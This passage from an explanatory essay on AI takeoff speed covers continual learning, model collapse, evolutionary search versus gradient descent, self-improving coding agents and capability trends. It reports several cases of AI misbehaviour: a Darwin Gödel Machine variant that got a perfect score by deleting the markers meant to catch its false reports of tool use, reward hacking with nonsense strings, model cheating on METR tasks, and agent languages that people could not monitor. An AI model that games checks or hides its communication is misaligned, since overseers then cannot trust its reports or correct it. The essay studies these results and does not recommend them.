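of the series and pass 46 percent of the levels. The system's results are close to what an agent that learned nothing would get if all the levels were equally hard for it. If later levels were harder, the same results could hide real learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to separate the two by hiding patterns in its tasks that a model can't know from training, so that only experience with earlier tasks can raise its score.

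Saving new skills in the weights is harder, because training on new material can damage old abilities. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, still call this a fundamental challenge. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing what is in the model's context. One exception is Cursor, which makes coding tools and has updated a model's weights from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

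Some developers expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The agents that Qin and colleagues tested that autumn did not have such a solution.

### Models that learn from earlier models

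A new model can also learn from text that an earlier one wrote, much as children learn from their parents. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how performance inevitably degrades when each generation trains only on the output of the last. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping real data in the training set and adding to it with each generation.

A single round of copying is less harmful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that training a large model once on data generated by other models didn't necessarily make it worse. But textbook-style generated text gave notably worse results in some tests, especially when there was little data.

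*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a training process closer to human culture. In each round, the researchers generate new questions that target the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers. They add these to all the earlier examples, then train a fresh copy of the same base model on the whole collection. Each model therefore starts with the same abilities as its predecessor but has more to learn from, much as children are born with the same kind of brain as their ancestors but into a society with more books.

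Pope is right that knowledge can already pass from one model to the next. But in this method the labeller decides what is correct, so the models don't do the selecting that Byrnes considers essential. AI already has most of what culture gave humans where a reliable checker exists, but elsewhere it still depends on people, or on its own uncertain judgement, to decide what is correct.

### Agents that leave records for each other

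Several groups have looked for something like culture among AI agents. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes an experiment with three agents that had no memory between turns. The agents could exchange messages and write in a shared text store, but the store steadily decayed, so text lasted only if they rewrote it. Without being told to, they cooperated, developed ways to manage the store, and produced complex texts that kept evolving.

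*TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave documents and other artifacts for one another. The agents extended earlier creations and formed rules and institutions, but only when the pressures on them, their limited abilities and the shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work. *GlossoGen* (2026) studied languages that agents develop among themselves. Based on how these languages pass to new agents, it concluded that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. It also found that the agents' communication could become impossible for people to monitor, even without any pressure to hide it.

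These experiments make it hard to argue that AI agents can't pass on what they learn. They are weaker evidence of a coming takeoff because, unlike a growing body of science, a tradition such as a shared language or a set of rules in a simulated world can grow more elaborate without making anyone more capable.

### How much learning is still lost

Pope's argument covers training better than it covers what models learn while they work. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 100,000 copies of a model, that each gains a year of experience, and that all of it then disappears. If the company could save just one part in 10,000 and give it to every copy, each would gain

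100,000 / 10,000 = 10 years

of experience, ten times what it had learned by itself. The true gain would be smaller, since many copies would learn the same things. But by Pope's own method of counting, AI may still have a large waste to remove.

Developers are already recovering some of this experience through notes, saved skills and retraining, which makes gradual improvement more likely than a single leap. A leap would require a method that suddenly saved much more. If the share in this example rose from one part in 10,000 to one in 100 within a few months, the copies would learn from each other a hundred times as fast. That change would be abrupt, though far smaller than the 100,000-fold advantage Pope calculated for culture.

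## Whether training a neural network is more like natural selection or like engineering

Pope and Byrnes think evolution is a poor model of AI training, while other researchers describe training as a kind of evolution. They are partly talking about different things. A training run sets a network's weights. Before the run, developers choose a recipe, which includes the network's structure, its data, the error to reduce and the amount of computing power. The research field tries many recipes and copies those that work. The resemblance to natural selection is close for the weights and weaker for the recipe. For the field, the resemblance is changing, as AI systems have begun to propose changes to recipes.

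### Two ways to reduce an error

Gradient descent moves each weight *w* by −*η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, a small step against the slope of the error *L*. The simplest evolutionary rule doesn't use slopes. It adds a small random number *ε* to every weight,

*w* → *w* + *ε*,

and keeps the new network if its error is no higher than the old one's. Otherwise it returns to the old network and tries again.

In the earlier toy network with one weight, the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The rule keeps a mutation of +0.1, which lowers the squared error from 16 to 14.44, and discards a mutation of −0.1, which raises the error to 17.64. Since only helpful mutations survive, the weight drifts towards 3. If the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, it moves by about 0.04 per trial on average.

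Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that this holds for a network of any design. When mutations are very small, each weight changes on average by

−(*σ* / √(2π)) × (∂*L*/∂*w*) / |∇*L*|

per trial, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the mutations and |∇*L*| is the overall steepness of the error. This is the direction that gradient descent takes, but the length of the step no longer depends on the steepness. The match is even closer if the rule sometimes keeps a harmful mutation, with a probability of e^(−*β*Δ*L*), where Δ*L* is the rise in error and *β* sets how strict the rule is. The average change is then −(*βσ*²/2) × ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of *βσ*²/2.

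Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 mutating copies closely followed gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 copies was almost the same as the network that gradient descent produced. Any single copy wanders randomly around the average.

The proof covers only a very simple kind of evolution, in which a single network undergoes small mutations. With larger mutations a network can still learn, but it follows a different path, and with very large ones it learns nothing. Because the proof involves only one network, it leaves out competition within a population and recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes. It also leaves out mutations that alter the network's structure, though changes in structure were a large part of how brains evolved.

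More importantly, the proof compares two ways of reducing the same error, whereas natural selection and AI developers have never optimized for the same thing. The result therefore answers the objection to E3 that random mutation and gradient descent are fundamentally different kinds of search, but not Christiano's objection that natural selection wasn't optimizing for what makes humans powerful.

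### What it costs to search without slopes

Testing a mutant gives only its score, whereas backpropagation, the standard method of computing slopes, gives a slope for every weight and typically takes about as much computation as two more tests. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that, under a few assumptions, evolution moves each trait along the slope of fitness on average, and that backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the same change.

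The difference grows with the size of the network. Suppose a developer estimates the slopes by testing *N* random mutations of a block of *d* weights and averaging the results. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that if the error surface is locally flat, like a tilted plane, the squared error of this estimate is

(*d* + 1) / *N*

times the squared length of the true gradient. A single block in a mid-sized language model can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. It would take about 16.8 million mutations before the random error in the estimate was no larger than the gradient itself.

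*Hyper-ES* (2026) describes the same problem geometrically. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the best one. The paper concludes that direct evolutionary search is ineffective and unstable for large language models, but in several experiments it has worked surprisingly well.

### Language models tuned by mutation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round they made just 30 randomly altered copies of the current model and scored them. They then changed the model by

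(*α* / *N*) × (*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + … + *Z*_N*ε*_N),

where *α* is a step size, *ε*₁ is the first copy's set of mutations, and *Z*₁ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, in standard deviations. The model therefore moves towards the copies that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and uses gradient steps to make the successful ones more likely. These are some of the scores, in percent:

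| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolutionary search did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested. In most cases it needed less than a fifth as many trial answers to match reinforcement learning. In a separate test that rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for straying from the original model. Evolutionary search didn't do this. The researchers suggest that it is harder to cheat because it improves the average score of many similar models, and when one model's score comes from a trick,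 the scores of the models most like it usually don't.

It is odd that 30 copies are enough, because with *d* weights and *N* copies, the random part of an update is about √(*d*/*N*) times as long as the useful part (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026). With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 times. The random part probably does so little harm because changing the weights in most directions hardly affects performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement when developers tune a trained model, and cites work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

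Dailey and colleagues also found that the method can work without finding better mutants. Partway through training, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. This happened with two language models of about 7 billion weights and with an image classifier of 60,000 weights. Suppose the current model scores 80 and three mutated copies score 74, 70 and 66. A rule that keeps only improvements would reject all three. The averaging rule adds some of the first copy's mutations and subtracts some of the third's, and the result can score 81.

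The copies are all about equally far from the original model, so mutation lowers their performance by a similar amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better. When Dailey and colleagues used smaller mutations, some copies did beat the original, but training was much slower because noise hid the differences between copies. Taking a small step toward only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging.

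So evolutionary search succeeds on large models by estimating a slope rather than by waiting for a single lucky mutation. In this it resembles a large breeding population, whose average shifts towards the variants that did relatively well. But a breeding population passes on the variants themselves, while the researchers discard every altered copy and keep only the adjusted original.

The language models in these tuning experiments had already learned language through gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also trained a small language model from scratch by mutation. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each mutation to a block of weights by multiplying a random column by a random row, so a block of 16.8 million weights needs only 8,192 random numbers. With 1,048,576 mutants per step, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per character-sized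 unit of text, compared with 3.58 for a similar-sized network trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But training by mutation took about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, and developers normally use better versions of gradient descent.

EGGROLL has been more practical for tuning. Sarkar and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13 to 30 percent on one mathematics competition and from 7 to 33 percent on another, in 12 hours on 32 processors. Kaya and Hashemi later halved the number of tests needed for each random direction. With a 14-billion-weight model and the same running time, their version scored 7.9 percentage points higher than EGGROLL on school mathematics problems and 8.1 points higher on harder ones.

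The random movement in evolutionary search may make a model worse at tasks it wasn't tuned on. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding by Abdi and colleagues that evolutionary search makes larger changes to a model than reinforcement learning does, and affects more of its weights. They associate this with worse performance on such tasks.

These experiments are strong evidence that mutation and selection can train a modern network. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, in very large networks, their update approaches the true gradient if the mutations are small enough. The choice between the two methods therefore affects the resources used and the side effects much more than the kind of process training is. Both make many small changes, and neither requires anyone to know what a particular weight does.

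### What corresponds to a genome

Weights may not be the right thing to compare with genes. *natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure, its starting state and the rules by which it learns. Developers choose the equivalents of all three for a neural network, including gradient descent as the learning rule. On this view, gradient descent corresponds to a child's learning, and natural selection corresponds to the developers' choices.

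The human genome has about 3 billion letters and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each connection the way weights do in a neural network. Instead, it specifies how the brain grows and learns. But newborn animals also have instincts they didn't learn, while a language model starts with random weights. Training therefore has to provide both what a child learns and some of what evolution gave the child at birth.

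This matters for the evolution precedent because the human rise followed changes to the genome, which corresponds here to the training recipe. If a small genetic change made brains much better learners, the AI equivalent would be a small change to the recipe, such as a new network structure or training method. Small gradient steps within a run wouldn't rule this out, just as slow learning by individual apes didn't rule out the evolution of humans.

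### Grown or crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* “Grown, Not Crafted”. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they say that AIs run on computers but are unlike traditional handcrafted software and break many assumptions people make about human inventions. The programmer of a tax calculator can point to the line that applies a certain rate, but nobody wrote the part of a language model that does arithmetic. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's site, they describe both gradient descent and natural selection as optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour.

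"Blindly" is right in that gradient descent doesn't use any understanding of what a weight is for. But the word can wrongly suggest random trial and error, when the training program uses the slopes to determine which way to move every weight.

The answer on the book's site to whether experts understand what is going on inside AIs is "No." That is slightly too strong. Researchers studying GPT-2 found components that copy a person's name to the place in a sentence where it belongs. When they disabled those components, others that normally did something different took over the copying. Engineers often test a part by removing it, but here that test could easily have suggested that the disabled components did nothing.

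In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. They wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So people can sometimes work out how a trained network does something, but usually only after training, much as biologists study organs they didn't design.

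The site also notes that past AI progress hasn't required much understanding of intelligence. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo notes that AI differs from bridge-building in this way. He concludes that AI researchers are more likely to overlook an important idea for a long time, because their broad ideas have little connection to the details that make networks work.

It also weakens DeepMind's explanation for T1, that a breakthrough on one part of a problem leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. A better engine does not improve a ship's hull, for example, but one improvement in training can make a model better at programming, translation and mathematics at the same time. Chips, data and training methods are still separate parts that can hold each other back.

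### What developers can predict

The best evidence for the engineering view is that developers can often predict the result of a training run before they pay for it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that their error closely followed

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training data. This kind of formula is called a scaling law. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion word fragments, it gives

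1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the error to 1.81. Other researchers later refitted the data and got different constants but the same kind of curve. OpenAI said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

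Natural selection provides no way to test a brain at a ten-thousandth of the size to see whether the full version is worthwhile. Developers can also choose the training data, whereas a species has to live in whatever surroundings it finds. They can also run ablations, training a model with and without one ingredient to see what that ingredient contributes. Dailey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced averaging with following the best copy.

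But scaling laws predict the average error over all the text, and an important ability may hardly affect that average. Suppose an ability matters for one word fragment in 10,000, and that learning it reduces the error on those fragments from 5 to 1. The average error then falls by only 0.0004, far less than the 0.12 that separates the two models above. A developer could therefore predict the average accurately without knowing that the new model would have the ability.

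Trends in smaller models predicted GPT-4's performance on one test but not another. OpenAI could use much smaller training runs to predict its success rate on most of a set of programming problems. But on a test of judging whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

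Scaling laws are compatible with the claim that AI is grown. A farmer can measure how wheat responds to fertiliser and predict next year's harvest fairly well without knowing how a leaf works. The farmer has much more control over how much wheat grows than over the design of the plant. Scaling laws are still valuable evidence for a gradual takeoff, because they show that more computing power usually reduces error steadily. They are a much less reliable guide to a new training recipe, which may follow a different curve, or to a particular ability that people would want to predict.

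### Programs that write the next program

Across the field, researchers try many variants of a training recipe, and others copy those that do well. That resembles natural selection, but researchers choose most changes for a reason, and they can combine ideas from rival laboratories. As Hanson pointed out, chimpanzees couldn't borrow a useful gene from humans. Researchers also decide which variants deserve a larger test, so they can keep working on a promising idea for years before it beats the standard method.

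AI systems now do part of this work. Qiu and colleagues mention using language models as “evolutionary operators”, meaning that a model proposes the mutations. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It stores a collection of programs with their scores and prompts a language model to modify some of the better ones. A separate program runs and scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve adds the promising ones to its collection.

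AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. By speeding up one operation, it reduced the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 percent.

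That last result is a small example of AI improving the process that produces AI. It would take 69 such savings in a row to halve the training time. Later improvements from the same method could be larger, but this one looks like ordinary industrial progress.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described in 2025, applies a similar method to itself. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent rewrites that program, tests the new version on coding problems, and adds it to an archive of starting points for later versions. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20 to 50 percent on one set of real software problems and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another. It improved less when the researchers removed either the archive or the agent's ability to rewrite itself.

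Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that always kept the better variant would have discarded them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from later in 2025, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Natural selection can't favour a gene because it will be useful to distant descendants, but this search makes a rough estimate of that future usefulness.

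The proposals are also informed by existing programs. Suppose a program would improve only if two particular lines changed together, and each line has 1,000 possible replacements. Random search would need about a million attempts on average to find the right pair, and a rule that tested one change at a time would reject both. A language model trained on similar programs might propose the pair within a few tries. Yudkowsky saw the same advantage in human programmers over natural selection.

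Unlike ordinary design, this process doesn't require anyone to understand why a program works. Most proposals fail, and the survivors are selected by score, which makes the scoring program a weak point. In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false reports. Human engineers can also cheat on a test, but they usually know its purpose.

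Guided variation of this kind could fit either precedent. It produces improvements much faster than random mutation, but it also has the features that usually make technology gradual, such as many small changes and the freedom to borrow from other designs. Its speed depends largely on how long it takes to test a proposal. AlphaEvolve can score many programs in minutes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the program around its language model, not the model's weights. Testing a new training recipe properly requires training a model with it, which takes months for the largest models.

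An automated search can avoid this delay by testing recipes on small models and using scaling laws to predict how they will perform on large ones. The more accurate these predictions are, the faster the search can go. But the search will tend to discard any recipe whose advantages appear only in large models. If someone eventually tries such a recipe at full size, the gain could arrive all at once.

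## What AI progress itself has looked like

A smooth record of AI progress supports the gradual view of takeoff less than it first appears to, because people on both sides of the dispute expected AI to improve fairly smoothly until it neared human ability. This weakens the case for treating the record as much better evidence about takeoff than biological evolution or earlier technologies.

### What a smooth record can show

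Suppose a forecaster divides the path from early chatbots to vastly superhuman AI into ten stages. On the gradual view, none of them contains a jump. On the threshold view, exactly one does, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. She starts out thinking the two views equally likely. After three smooth stages, the record is

1 / 0.7 = 1.4

times as likely on the gradual view as on the threshold view, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Her probability for the gradual view rises from 50 to only 59 percent. After nine smooth stages the ratio is 1 / 0.1, or 10, and her probability reaches 91 percent.

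Christiano's and Yudkowsky's actual views are more complicated. Christiano allows for some jumps, which lowers the ratio, and Yudkowsky thinks trends often break long before any threshold, which raises it. Forecasters also disagree about how many stages have passed, because AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and does badly at others.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI would reach human level. Christiano expected GPT-3's successors to improve gradually until they reached it, whereas Yudkowsky suspected that AI might need key changes in architecture to go much further. Since then, developers have got very far with larger networks of broadly the same kind and much more reinforcement learning, which counts in Christiano's favour.

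### AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 at Go, a board game for which the methods used in chess had not worked well. Two months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combined both with a search through possible continuations.

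AlphaGo also won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player who wins a share *p* of games is ahead by

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 400 × log₁₀(499) = about 1,080 points.

Yudkowsky wrote at the time that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. But DeepMind's paper had reported only that people expected such a win to be at least a decade away. The size of the jump in years depends on how fast earlier programs had been improving. AlphaGo's lead equaled about 11 years of progress if they had gained 100 Elo points a year, and about 5 years if they had gained 200.

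*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* accepts that AlphaGo was a real discontinuity. Christiano said in 2021 that he found it very unsurprising. DeepMind had put far more people and computing power into Go than earlier programmers could, and used over a thousand processors in the match against the European champion. So AlphaGo is a poor counterexample to T1, which covers only technologies that many people are working to improve. It does show that a rich laboratory can cause a discontinuity by entering a neglected field, but that would be harder to repeat for AI as a whole, since the leading laboratories already spend enormous sums on it.

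### The olympiad wager

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to make testable predictions. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano first gave it less than 4 percent, but raised his estimate to 8 percent after looking up past contests and finding that four correct answers out of six were often enough for gold. Forecasters on Metaculus also put the chance at about 8 percent, and their median date for an AI winning gold was 2039.

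In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Neither model solved the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano had separately given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, so that prediction held up.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so a forecaster who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement by about 2 to 1. Christiano had calculated in advance that such bets would provide little evidence. If he gave each of eight events a 4 percent chance, Yudkowsky gave each 12 percent, and none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of 2. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5.

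The result also has little to do with thresholds, because a slightly weaker version came first. DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024. Yudkowsky based his 16 percent on two other beliefs rather than on the evolution precedent. He thought theorem-proving had unexploited potential, and that confident predictions of what AI can't do are rarely reliable more than two years ahead. Christiano was wrong about how fast mathematical ability would rise, and Yudkowsky's greater uncertainty gave him the better forecast on this question.

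### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, models rarely got three-digit sums right until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly.

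Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. If an answer is ten symbols long, a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the model scores *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

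This is a convincing account of many apparent jumps, but partial credit isn't always the right measure. A payroll program that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless. GPT-3's average error was close to trend, but some commentators on the 2021 debate made the similar complaint that hardly anyone had used that trend to predict what the model would be able to do. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast benchmarks or revenue, and that critics who thought these were the wrong measures should propose others.

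### Steep scores from a steady trend

Scores on a fixed set of questions can rise steeply even when the scoring is fair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one, since both score zero, or a good one from a superb one. The test separates models only in the middle of its range, which they pass through quickly.

A standard formula gives a model of ability *θ* a chance of

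1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

of answering a question, where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented test on which every question has a *b* of 160 and an *a* of 0.3, and suppose that ability rises by 14 points a year:

| Months | Ability | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 147 | 2% |
| 12 | 154 | 14% |
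| 18 | 161 | 57% |
| 24 | 168 | 92% |
| 30 | 175 | 99% |

The score rises by 78 points in the year after month 12, although ability never speeds up.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, the foundation confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, so nearly 30 points came from the software around the model.

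The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

These scores are easier to compare as odds of success, because steady progress on the invented test multiplies the odds by about 67 each year. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose 27-fold in 13 months. That is a dramatic change for freelancers, but steady improvement in ability could produce it. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, Astra's odds were at least 230 times those of the best model eight months earlier. The scores alone don't show whether this test separates models unusually sharply or models improved unusually fast at this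 kind of task, perhaps because developers aimed at it once it was public.

### The change of slope

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a higher ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. It reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

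Time horizons rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, which is almost 15 doublings, or one about every six months. The rate has increased. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts an older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year with a recent one of about tenfold, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Some forecasters thought AI progress could jump in 2025 because laboratories were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and finishing several very large training runs. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that such a jump might have produced time horizons of 8 hours by then. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He estimated that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

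Progress then surprised people by being faster than expected. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon of any model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though the plausible range for the new model's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours.

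The speed-up doesn't seem to result from how METR estimates the time humans need for each task. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those estimates and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through that easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so rapid growth since then is more impressive than the same growth would have been earlier.

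Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so provide ample material for reinforcement learning.

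In a later update, Epoch AI put the index's growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models, against 6 for the others. The best score also jumped when the first reasoning models appeared, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September, when the old trend would have given 131.4. The extra 5.3 points equal about ten months of progress at the earlier rate, or three to thirteen months given Epoch's uncertainty range for the new model's score.

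That hardly counts as a jump by the standard AI Impacts used for other technologies, where even a moderate jump is worth ten years of progress. But AI improves so fast that this standard is nearly impossible to meet. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A jump from 17 hours to 17 working years in a single model would be astonishing, but it would miss the cutoff because it is only about eleven doublings, or less than four years of progress.

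One recent result looks more like a break from the trend. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast the length of tasks that models could do without first writing out their reasoning. They expected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra, an OpenAI model, probably already manages 15 to 40 minutes, roughly three years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

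### What the scales now miss

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The scoring of cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). That is a 24-fold difference, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A one-year jump or a slowdown could easily go unnoticed in data this uncertain.

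Work inside companies is also much messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, some of the rapid growth on benchmarks reflects skill at tidy, checkable tasks. But four months is a short period, and a model can be far behind on messy work and still improve at it quickly.

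METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its task suite in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

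### AI that improves AI

Neither precedent contains quite the feedback that now matters most. Apes had no part in designing later apes, and although engineers used steam engines to build better ones, no engine worked out the next design. A simple equation shows what happens when a technology contributes to its own research:

rate of progress = *H* + *kA*,

where *A* is the level of AI, *H* is what people contribute and *k* is how much each unit of AI adds. When *A* is small, people do nearly all the work and progress follows a straight line. Later the second term dominates and progress becomes exponential. The curve never breaks, yet data from its early part reveal little about *k*. If AI takes two years to double the speed of research, it quadruples it after four years and multiplies it by eight after six.

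Christiano thought this was the right kind of model but too simple. He expected research to go perhaps twice as fast by the time AI did most of it, and then to accelerate hyperbolically. He argued that the handover would be smooth because AI takes over research when it becomes slightly better at it than people, so at first it should improve AI about as fast as people did. If AI could do the work far faster, it would have taken over sooner.

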